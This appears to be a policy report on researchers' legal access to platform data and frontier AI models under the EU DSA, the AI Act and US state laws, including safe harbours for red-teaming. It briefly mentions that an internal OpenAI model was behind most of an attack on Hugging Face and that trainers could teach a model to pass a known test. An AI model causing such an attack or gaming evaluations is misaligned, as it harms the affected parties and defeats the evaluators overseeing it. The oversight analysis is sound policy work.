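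A developer can protect an AI model's weights by letting an evaluator send in a program that measures activity inside the model, and returning only the measurements. This method protects the public less well, because an expert usually has to read a helpful-only model's instructions for an attack to judge whether they are useful. Blocking every dangerous answer would prevent the evaluation as well as the misuse, and it wouldn't settle what the evaluator may publish.

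Secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that can run a program without revealing the data inside, could let a developer and an evaluator work together without showing each other everything, but they also have technical limits. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. Existing enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

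The delegated act lets a platform run the environment itself, and the operator's listed duties don't include hiding researchers' programs from the platform, so TikTok might be able to see exactly what a team was looking for. An outside operator would reduce this problem, but it would still rely on the platform to send the right data. A signed record of which program ran can't prove that TikTok supplied every relevant video.

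A public research centre would usually be the better host for platform data, but a developer should normally keep a frontier model on its own servers, because moving the weights to another organisation would give thieves a second place to attack. A regulator or another outside body should hold a copy of the access logs. The developer's security staff may need to watch for misuse while a test is running, but the people who train the model shouldn't see the questions, since they could teach it to pass that particular test.

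## Legal duties, penalties and protection for researchers

X came under a legal duty to give researchers access to its public data in late August 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it for failing to do so, and the changes it promised are not due until about mid-January 2027. Even so, the duty led to a fine and a court order, neither of which would have been possible under a voluntary scheme. Frontier AI developers now have legal duties too, but none of the laws written for AI gives independent researchers a right to test a model.

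### The fine on X

According to Marsh and Seiling, €40 million of X's €120 million fine was for researcher access. The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor public archive of advertisements. X had been selling equivalent data for $5,000 a month. Roughly 760 customers would have to pay that for a year to cover the €40 million, so X lost money if it was turning researchers away to sell them subscriptions.

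The fine could have been far larger. *The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has since fined the shopping sites Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

The Commission also ordered X to stop rejecting researchers because of their location, their lack of an affiliation or a narrow reading of "systemic risk". X had to give researchers free access to its API without undue delay, let them ask for higher quotas, and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. The dates below come mostly from the Commission's list of its enforcement actions.

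| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late August 2023 | X's duty to give researchers public data takes effect |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| 12 July 2024 | The Commission publishes preliminary findings against X |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X |
| Mid-April 2026 | X's plan for fixing the problems is due |
| 15 June 2026 | The board of national regulators finds the plan insufficient |
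| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts a revised plan |
| About mid-January 2027 | X's changes are due |

The 2024 European Parliament elections and the 2025 German election both took place between the start of the duty and the fine.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, calls X's first set of remedies inadequate. He welcomes the revised plan but suspects that X may have offered it mainly to avoid daily penalties. He also objects to its promise that X will not exclude eligible researchers "in error", which implies that the earlier refusals were honest mistakes. The Commission has published too little of the plan for outsiders to know how the new screening will work, so researchers will have to apply to find out.

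The European Commission says that an outside auditor will check the changes and that X must carry out any recommendations in full. Bekavac and Palmieri warn that the auditor could confirm that X has an application portal and a fee waiver without checking whether the data is complete. They point out that auditors of the DSA's risk rules have mostly checked only procedures. After X received the only critical report in the first round of those audits, it hired a different auditor.

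X and its owner, Elon Musk, are also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. They filed their appeals on 16 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In September, the US government applied to join the case on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice objects mainly to the Commission holding Musk himself and his other companies liable for what X did (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission told reporters that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

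The court could reject the Commission's view of who has to pay without overturning its reading of Article 40. But if it annulled the findings on researcher access, other platforms would have less reason to follow them. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers, has also asked to join the case.

### Why the scraping ruling matters

Before the decision, X's terms prohibited researchers from scraping, for example by writing a program to save public posts about an election instead of waiting for X to grant access. X could close a researcher's account for this or sue for breach of contract. Marsh and Seiling also report concerns that applying for official access could increase the legal risk, because researchers who sign a platform's terms take on extra liability if they also scrape.

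The Commission ruled that a contractual ban on independent collection directly contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers can therefore start collecting data without X's permission, but only if they meet the legal conditions, including those on data security. They must also follow data-protection law.

Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X's new terms will say only that the contract does not forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has not promised to exempt their programs from the systems that detect and block scrapers, so a researcher could be safe from a contract claim and still collect no data.

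The decision also binds only X, although it shows how the Commission would probably treat the same ban on other platforms. AliExpress had already accepted automated collection as part of a settlement in 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* found stricter terms on other platforms in December 2025. LinkedIn banned scraping, while Meta, TikTok and YouTube allowed it only with their approval.

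Researchers need an independent way to get data even when official access works, because companies attach conditions to official access. Democracy Reporting International found that Meta asks to see drafts of publications, and that TikTok requires seven days to review them for privacy risks. X can require researchers to delete data within 24 hours. These terms may have legitimate purposes, but they let a company see criticism early or have the evidence behind it deleted.

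An independent copy also lets researchers check the official data, as Bekavac and Mayer did with Meta's research tool. A researcher who used only the tool would have had less data and no obvious reason to distrust it.

### Meta and TikTok

The Commission has moved more slowly against the other large social networks. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to get and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta* that four platforms had now received findings on researcher access. These were presumably X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

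Only X has received a final decision on the subject. The European Commission's list, updated in July 2026, shows none for the others, although the Commission opened its first proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that April. Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok's commitments of December 2025 cover advertising. Meta's became binding in November 2026 and cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

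Meta denies breaking the law and argues that it has improved its data tools since the DSA took effect, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. TikTok argues that relaxing its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, and has asked regulators to explain how to satisfy both laws. That request has some merit, because the EU's data-protection board has still not published its promised guidance on researcher access. But TikTok already gives university researchers an API while limiting civil society groups to a restricted environment that returns only totals, and the GDPR doesn't obviously require this difference in access for public posts.

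### Suing for access

The Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI) sued X on 4 February 2025 rather than wait for the Commission. It sought data on the German election later that month, and the Berlin Regional Court ruled in its favour in less than 72 hours (Euronews, 2025). The court later lifted the order because it found that DRI had waited too long to sue, and German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act quickly.

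DRI tried again before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026. This time it set X strict deadlines and went to court as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction over the case. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to provide access through its API until 30 June, with no quota.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains why the question of where to sue came first. Companies normally have to be sued where they are based, which for X means Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and few research projects could pay the costs if they lost. The Berlin court got around this rule by treating X's refusal to provide data as a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sometimes sue at home.

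It then went through X's objections:

- X argued that only individuals could be researchers. The court held that organisations qualify too.
- X called DRI an activist organisation with political aims. The court did not accept that this disqualified it.
- X criticised DRI's data protection without identifying a specific fault. The court found DRI's description of who could open the data and how it would secure them good enough.
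- DRI wanted posts from 1 January to 30 June, about three months on either side of the vote. The court considered this proportionate.

Most importantly, the court held that researchers have their own right under Article 40(12), which they can enforce without the Commission. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues know of no earlier ruling anywhere that recognised such a right. They work for DRI and the group that helped it sue, so they have reason to emphasise the victory. Still, the order is significant because a small organisation got a ruling about two months before the election it wanted to study, while the Commission needed two years to finish its investigation of X.

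Other researchers can't count on the same result. German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the EU's own courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. The fast procedure also suits election research better than most other research. A team studying how TikTok affects teenagers over several years would struggle to show that it needed the data by a particular week, and an ordinary lawsuit could outlast its grant.

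### Retaliation against researchers

Companies have also sued researchers. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping data in breach of the platform's terms. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X appealed. In 2021, Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch over a project that studied Instagram with data from volunteers, and AlgorithmWatch shut the project down.

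Counting lawsuits understates the problem because, as AlgorithmWatch's case shows, a company with hundreds of lawyers may need only a letter to stop a small organisation's research. The ruling on scraping removes one of the legal arguments a company could make in such a letter, at least against eligible researchers studying risks in the EU. It does not help researchers in the US who fall outside Article 40.

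Since the fine, more of the pressure has come from the US government. In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had been a leading advocate of the DSA, and leaders of groups that monitor online hate. In January, the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X and presented it as evidence of secret censorship, although the part about researchers concerned data that anyone could buy.

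Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the committee also published documents with the unredacted names of European disinformation researchers, some of them linked to DRI. During the Berlin case, X's lawyers argued that DRI's research was itself election interference. A university can insure itself against a lawsuit but can do little to protect a doctoral student whose name ends up in a political campaign. A researcher who needs to attend conferences in the US may choose a different subject.

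It is hard to know how much American opposition has slowed enforcement. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributed the slow pace partly to legal complexity and partly to tension with Washington over trade and the war in Ukraine. Even so, the Commission has fined an American company and continued its case against Meta. Most leading frontier developers are American, so a European right to test their models would probably meet the same opposition.

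### What binds AI developers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself, a power similar to what outside evaluators want. If officials suspect, for example, that a developer has underestimated how much its model could help someone make a toxin, they can request documents and, if those do not settle whether the developer is following the law, evaluate the model. They can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk as the Act defines it, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission.

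The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is half the DSA's maximum, but a fine at that rate would still be large for Google.

Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so the power to evaluate models is only four months old. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

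Under the AI Act, an appointed expert works on the Commission's question, and researchers can't apply to pursue their own. The DSA gives regulators access to platforms' data for supervision and gives researchers a separate right of access. The AI Act provides access only for supervision.

California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside testers, and report how much those testers were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside testers could probably comply by saying so. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not extend that protection to outsiders who find them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

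New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act doesn't require developers to give outside researchers access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, goes further on outside scrutiny but is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors.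 X changed its auditor after a bad report, which shows that this arrangement is weak even under a binding law.

| Rule | Legal force | Outsiders who get access | Maximum penalty | Right for an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40 of the DSA | Binding | Researchers who meet the conditions | 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Experts appointed by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
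| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators the developer accepts | None of its own | No |
| California's frontier law | Binding since January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors the developer hires | None of its own | No |

The only partial exception is ChatGPT, which the Commission designated under the DSA in August 2026 because of its number of users.

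### Safe harbours for people who test models

A researcher who can't demand access can still test a released model as a customer, but may lose the account for doing so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The idea came partly from social media, where companies had threatened researchers and closed their accounts, and lawyers and academics had then spent years asking platforms for a similar promise.

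Longpre and colleagues divide the promise into two parts. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed ordinary rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Someone testing whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon has to ask for exactly what the usage policy forbids, and an automated system may not be able to distinguish that person from a criminal. A promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who lose their accounts soon after they start testing. X's new terms on scraping also leave researchers' accounts unprotected.

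Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to keep criminals from passing as researchers. Universities or non-profits could vet people before they start, so that the developer would not choose its own critics. Alternatively, the developer could suspend an account and then offer a fair appeal, with reasons. An appeals process would be easier to set up, but the suspension would interrupt the research, and a developer that judged its own appeals could still favour friendly researchers.

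The proposal also does not change criminal law. A person who used a model to attack a real hospital would still be criminally liable, even if they planned to publish their findings.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers how researchers report the flaws they find. Software companies have long-established ways to receive reports of security holes, but a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not know whom to tell. The paper proposes a standard report form, and disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them. It also proposes a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

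Developers have adopted parts of this. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta had promised to protect security research but kept the final say on who was acting in good faith. Researchers therefore could not be sure they were protected, because a company that disliked their findings would also decide whether its promise applied. None of the three had promised the full technical safe harbour.

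The EU's Code of Practice has since added a promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused to. The promise is the strongest written protection so far, but it appears in the measure about evaluators the developer has accepted, so it might well not cover a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account.

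In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a related request from researchers for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It recommended against the exemption, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts and not from that law. This supports the case for a technical safe harbour, which only the developers or a new law could provide.

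A safe harbour would take few resources and could start immediately. It would help most with released models, which researchers can already access. It would not help researchers who need an unreleased model, because they have no account to protect.

### Voluntary access and compulsion

The case for letting developers decide who gets access is stronger than it would seem from the platforms' record alone. METR's investigators were inside OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, while regulators had not approved any vetted requests for platform data after more than ten months. OpenAI could also expand the visit without a new application.

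Trust also matters because a law can't easily compel people to be candid. OpenAI let its researchers talk to the investigators. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may answer only the question asked, and a company under a legal order may send a lawyer to the meeting instead of the engineer. Compulsion could therefore give evaluators more formal access but less explanation of what they are looking at.

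However, those advantages last only as long as the company wants them to, as researchers learned when Twitter and Meta withdrew their tools. Some very large platforms and search engines had also committed, under an EU code on disinformation, to support an independent body for vetting researchers. Democracy Reporting International reports that all of them withdrew from this commitment in January 2025. The companies it reviewed have also stopped publishing how many researchers they accept, which they used to do under the same code.

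Neither commitment would have cost them much, but they dropped both, and no regulator could fine them for it. The same could happen under the White House Accord, since a company that hires an auditor in December because the president asked could let the contract lapse under the next president.

Compulsion has a mixed record, but a better one than voluntary access. Meta opened far more Instagram accounts to researchers in November 2024, seven months after the Commission began proceedings, and more again in November 2025, just after the preliminary findings. The timing doesn't prove that the Commission caused either change. Still, Meta defends itself by citing the changes it has made since the DSA took effect, and nothing comparable happened on Twitter when access depended on goodwill. Samuel goes further and argues that platforms have opened their data only because they were forced to.

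X is the hardest case for supporters of compulsory access. It faced a clear duty, a public investigation and a regulator that could impose large fines, yet it approved very few researchers. The law did eventually make X produce a plan. But the first fine came 27 months after the duty began, and a frontier model that was new at the start of such a period could be obsolete by the end. The developer would have been fined for ignoring evaluators, but nobody would have tested the model while it was current.

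Larger fines would help only somewhat, because the delay came before the penalty. DRI's second lawsuit suggests a better remedy. An AI law could give approved evaluators their own right to access and let them ask a local court for an urgent order, without waiting for a regulator to finish an investigation. A judge could order access within days if the evaluator was already approved and the only dispute was whether the developer had to provide it.

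Urgent court orders for access to models would be riskier than those for public posts, because a judge who wrongly grants someone access to a helpful-only model can't undo what that person learns from it. The fast procedure should therefore cover ordinary queries and leave the most dangerous kinds of access to a specialist regulator. Developers could still offer more access than the law required, as OpenAI did with METR, and evaluators would still have a legal right to access if developers stopped inviting them.

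## ChatGPT under Article 40

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot that researchers can study through Article 40. Once the duties apply, a university team should have a reasonable case for requesting data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but it will have almost no chance of using the same right to test OpenAI's next model.

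### The start date and the regulator

The designation rests on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission published the number without endorsing the method behind it. Only two search engines had been designated before, Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million. ChatGPT's count has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

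Sources differ on when OpenAI's duties start. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) puts it at the end of November, probably by mistake, since that is only three months after the announcement. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the date of notification. If it was 31 August, the day of the announcement, the duties start at the very end of December.

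Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán will decide on requests for vetted researcher access because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland. If a team applied on the first Monday of January, the regulator's 80-working-day deadline would fall around the end of April, after the first round of France's presidential election.

### Whether the designation covers the chat

ChatGPT can answer a question by searching the web and linking to what it finds, or by replying from what the model learned in training. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but that description leaves open whether the designation covers both kinds of answer.

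On the narrower reading, the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function. Stan (2026) relays a Politico report to this effect in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. In Stan's example, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

This reading has decent support. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and OpenAI's user count covers only the search function. The Commission has also designated other services because of one part of them. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 for its Channels feature, and Snapchat for its social network rather than its messaging.

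A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for a wider reading. Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess the risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. If it does, a team could use the vetted route, which is open to research on those risks, to ask for data on how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention suicide, even when it doesn't search the web. The Commission's announcement also refers to "any related system" when describing its new powers to investigate, with the qualifier "where applicable".

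Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access. In their view, a model that learned from much of the internet does the same job as a search engine's index. That seems a stretch, because without web access the model doesn't search any websites. They also concede that the DSA's definition of a search engine's users, which refers to "indexed" information, is a potential problem for their argument.

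ChatGPT itself decides when to search, and it searches for about 46 per cent of queries, so a single conversation can include both search and chat. Suppose someone asks when the polls close, and ChatGPT replies from memory with the hours for the previous election. The mistake was failing to search, so a law that covers the search function ought to cover that reply too. The wider reading, under which the law covers ChatGPT as a whole, looks right for a case like this. It is much less secure for a conversation that doesn't involve looking things up, such as one in which someone rehearses an argument with their mother.

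The Commission has done little to settle the matter. In 2025 it told reporters that a language model could come under the DSA if it was part of a designated service, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. That favours the wider reading, but the remark was general and came ten months before the decision. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) pointed out on 2 September that the decision was still unpublished. Mast, a researcher at Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers the classification defensible.

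There seems to have been no public clarification since then. OpenAI has updated its DSA page since the designation, but it still counts only users of "our online search features" there and mentions neither the designation nor researcher access. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that, as of February, no court had interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI. Coimisiún na Meán may therefore have to take a position when it receives the first request about a conversation.

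### Two invented requests

The two requests below are invented, and no regulator has ruled on anything like them. In both, the applicants work at a Dutch university and meet the conditions on affiliation, independence and funding.

In the citation request, the team asks which news sites ChatGPT linked to when people in France asked about the presidential election in March and April 2027. In the weapons request, the team asks to test a model that OpenAI has not released, to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

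| Condition | Citation request | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| Designated service | Passes, because the links come from web searches | Fails, because the model is not part of ChatGPT |
| Risk in the EU | Passes, as a risk to elections and media pluralism | Doubtful, because the subject fits but nobody in the EU can use the model yet |
| Data held | Probably passes, if OpenAI can pick out the election questions | Fails, because the results don't exist until someone runs the test |
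| Necessity | Passes for totals, but probably not for whole conversations | Strong case, because outsiders have no other way to find out |
| Security | Passes for totals | Probably fails |

The dispute over scope hardly affects the citation request, since ChatGPT provides links mostly when it has searched. But on the narrower reading, the team could not find out how often ChatGPT answered election questions without any source, which would be a useful comparison.

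OpenAI presumably stores the links, because users can reopen old conversations. But Lorente and Gardhouse report that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, so those from early March would be gone before the regulator decided at the end of April.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI may not label conversations by topic, and could then object that a dataset of "election questions" doesn't exist. The team could avoid this by asking for links from conversations that contain a candidate's name. OpenAI could find those with a simple search of records it already has.

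To show necessity, the team would have to explain to the regulator why it couldn't get the data by asking ChatGPT. The team could send it a thousand questions, but the answers would show which sites ChatGPT cites to researchers in Utrecht, not what voters in Lyon asked or saw. Daily totals for each news site would answer the research question, so the team would struggle to justify reading the conversations themselves, which would reveal people's political opinions.

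Totals also largely satisfy the security condition, as long as OpenAI leaves out very small numbers. The number of links to *Le Monde* on a given day reveals little about how OpenAI chooses sources, which the company might claim is a trade secret.

So the citation request should succeed on its merits, but it may not in practice. By the end of 2025, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight Article 40 applications received by Germany's regulator, according to PPC Land.

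The regulator would probably refuse the weapons request at the first condition, before OpenAI had to object. The wider reading of the designation doesn't help much, because a related system presumably has to be connected to ChatGPT as people use it. That connection gets closer as the release approaches. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that OpenAI must assess the risks before it adds functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. But OpenAI does that assessment itself, and the duty doesn't let outsiders test the model.

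The subject of the weapons request fits the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse count help with designing biological threats among ChatGPT's risks to public security, a category on the DSA's list. But Article 40 gives access to data, and the team wants to use a model. OpenAI would also have a strong confidentiality objection, because its competitors may not know about the model.

The team would do better to ask about the version of ChatGPT that people already use. It could request data on how many times in six months ChatGPT's filters blocked EU users' questions about making pathogens, and the results of any tests on the subject that OpenAI ran for its DSA risk assessment. Those records would concern a designated service and might well exist.

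Unlike the citation request, this one depends heavily on the dispute over scope, because many of those conversations would not involve a web search. The data would also mainly show what people had tried and what OpenAI had looked for.

### What counts as public on ChatGPT

On TikTok, the public-data route covers millions of posts. ChatGPT has no equivalent, because it generates each answer for one person.

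Lorente and Gardhouse describe two kinds of material that ChatGPT users can make visible to others. Paying users can create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with extra instructions and documents, and publish them where any registered user can search for them. A researcher could reasonably ask for a list of these, for instance to find the ones that give diet advice and check whether they are safe for teenagers. Users can also share a conversation through a link that anyone can open. These conversations are harder to classify because there is no public directory of them, and a researcher can't find one without the link.

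The answers themselves matter much more. A sensible reading of Article 40(12) would cover any answer that a member of the public could get by asking, but not other people's conversations. A stricter reading would treat all answers as private, and the public route would then cover almost nothing important on ChatGPT. But Article 40(12) also applies to search engines, and search results don't appear until someone types a query either. If that made them private, researchers would have almost no right to access data from Google Search.

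On that reading, researchers could ask OpenAI for a free way to send ChatGPT large numbers of questions and collect the replies. They might also be able to do this without asking OpenAI. The Commission's ruling on scraping in the X case could protect a program that put 500 election questions to ChatGPT every morning, although OpenAI would no doubt dispute that ChatGPT's answers are public data.

This would be the closest thing in the DSA to a right to test a released model, but it would be narrow. Researchers would have only black-box access with the safeguards on, and could study only risks in the EU. Their test accounts would also lack a real user's history, which can change the model's answers. To find out what actual voters saw, researchers would need the vetted route or volunteers who share their conversations.

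Advertisements should be easier to study. OpenAI began showing them to European users in August 2026 and, as the provider of a designated service, will have to publish an archive of them.

### What a user threshold leaves out

ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU between October 2024 and March 2025, Search Engine Land reported, 3.7 million short of the 45 million threshold. Over the next six months, the average was 120.4 million. A version of ChatGPT that could help someone plan a cyberattack would have been about equally dangerous in both periods, but only the second average was high enough for designation.

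The number of users is a sensible measure of risk for some harms. If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for an election, the damage grows with the number of people who read the answer. But building a biological weapon takes only one capable user, so the number of users is a poor measure of that risk.

The DSA's threshold therefore produces some odd results. The gaming platform Roblox is covered, with 46.6 million monthly users. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations because of what it can do, so the model almost certainly has far too few users to be covered.

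The Commission can also end a service's designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. Stripchat's extra duties lapsed four months later. If ChatGPT lost enough users, researchers could lose their right of access even though OpenAI still ran the same model.

Models that a company uses only internally have no public users to count toward designation. The OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was one of these, so the designation of ChatGPT would not have given researchers a way to ask about it. The designation also names only ChatGPT, not the models it runs on, so a bank's customer-service chatbot built on the same model as ChatGPT is presumably outside it.

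Researchers are very unlikely to get access to the model's weights. The DSA doesn't define "data", so they could argue that weights qualify. But they would then have to show that they needed the weights themselves to study a risk in the EU, when records or test results might be enough. OpenAI could also object that a leak would let others run its model, and the regulator would have good reason to agree.

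Mast suggests that the two EU laws could complement each other: the AI Act would deal with risks from the model, and the DSA with the service as people use it. This division makes sense for regulators, who have powers under both laws, but it leaves researchers with a right to study only the service. Under the AI Act, only the Commission and its appointed experts can demand access to a model.

### Which assistants could come next

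Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they pass 45 million users. The law firm Burges Salmon gives its clients much the same warning in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, because the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does, not what OpenAI calls it. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can search the web, so they are obvious candidates if they have enough users in the EU.

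The Commission needs a user count before it can designate a search engine as very large. Search engines have to publish this count every six months, and OpenAI has reported figures for ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024. A company that doesn't regard its assistant as a search engine might not publish a count, and the Commission would then have to ask for it.

Article 40 already applies to some AI features because they belong to a designated service. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 under the rules that apply to X. AlgorithmWatch's pending request about AI Overviews likewise relies on the designation of Google Search.

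Lorente and Gardhouse also mention Meta's chatbot, which has begun to share users' conversations publicly. They think this could make it an online platform, which would give researchers a much clearer right to those conversations than to private chats with ChatGPT.

OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold in October 2025, and researchers will be able to apply for data about 14 months later. The process should be faster for the next chatbot, since the Commission has now decided that a chatbot can be a search engine.
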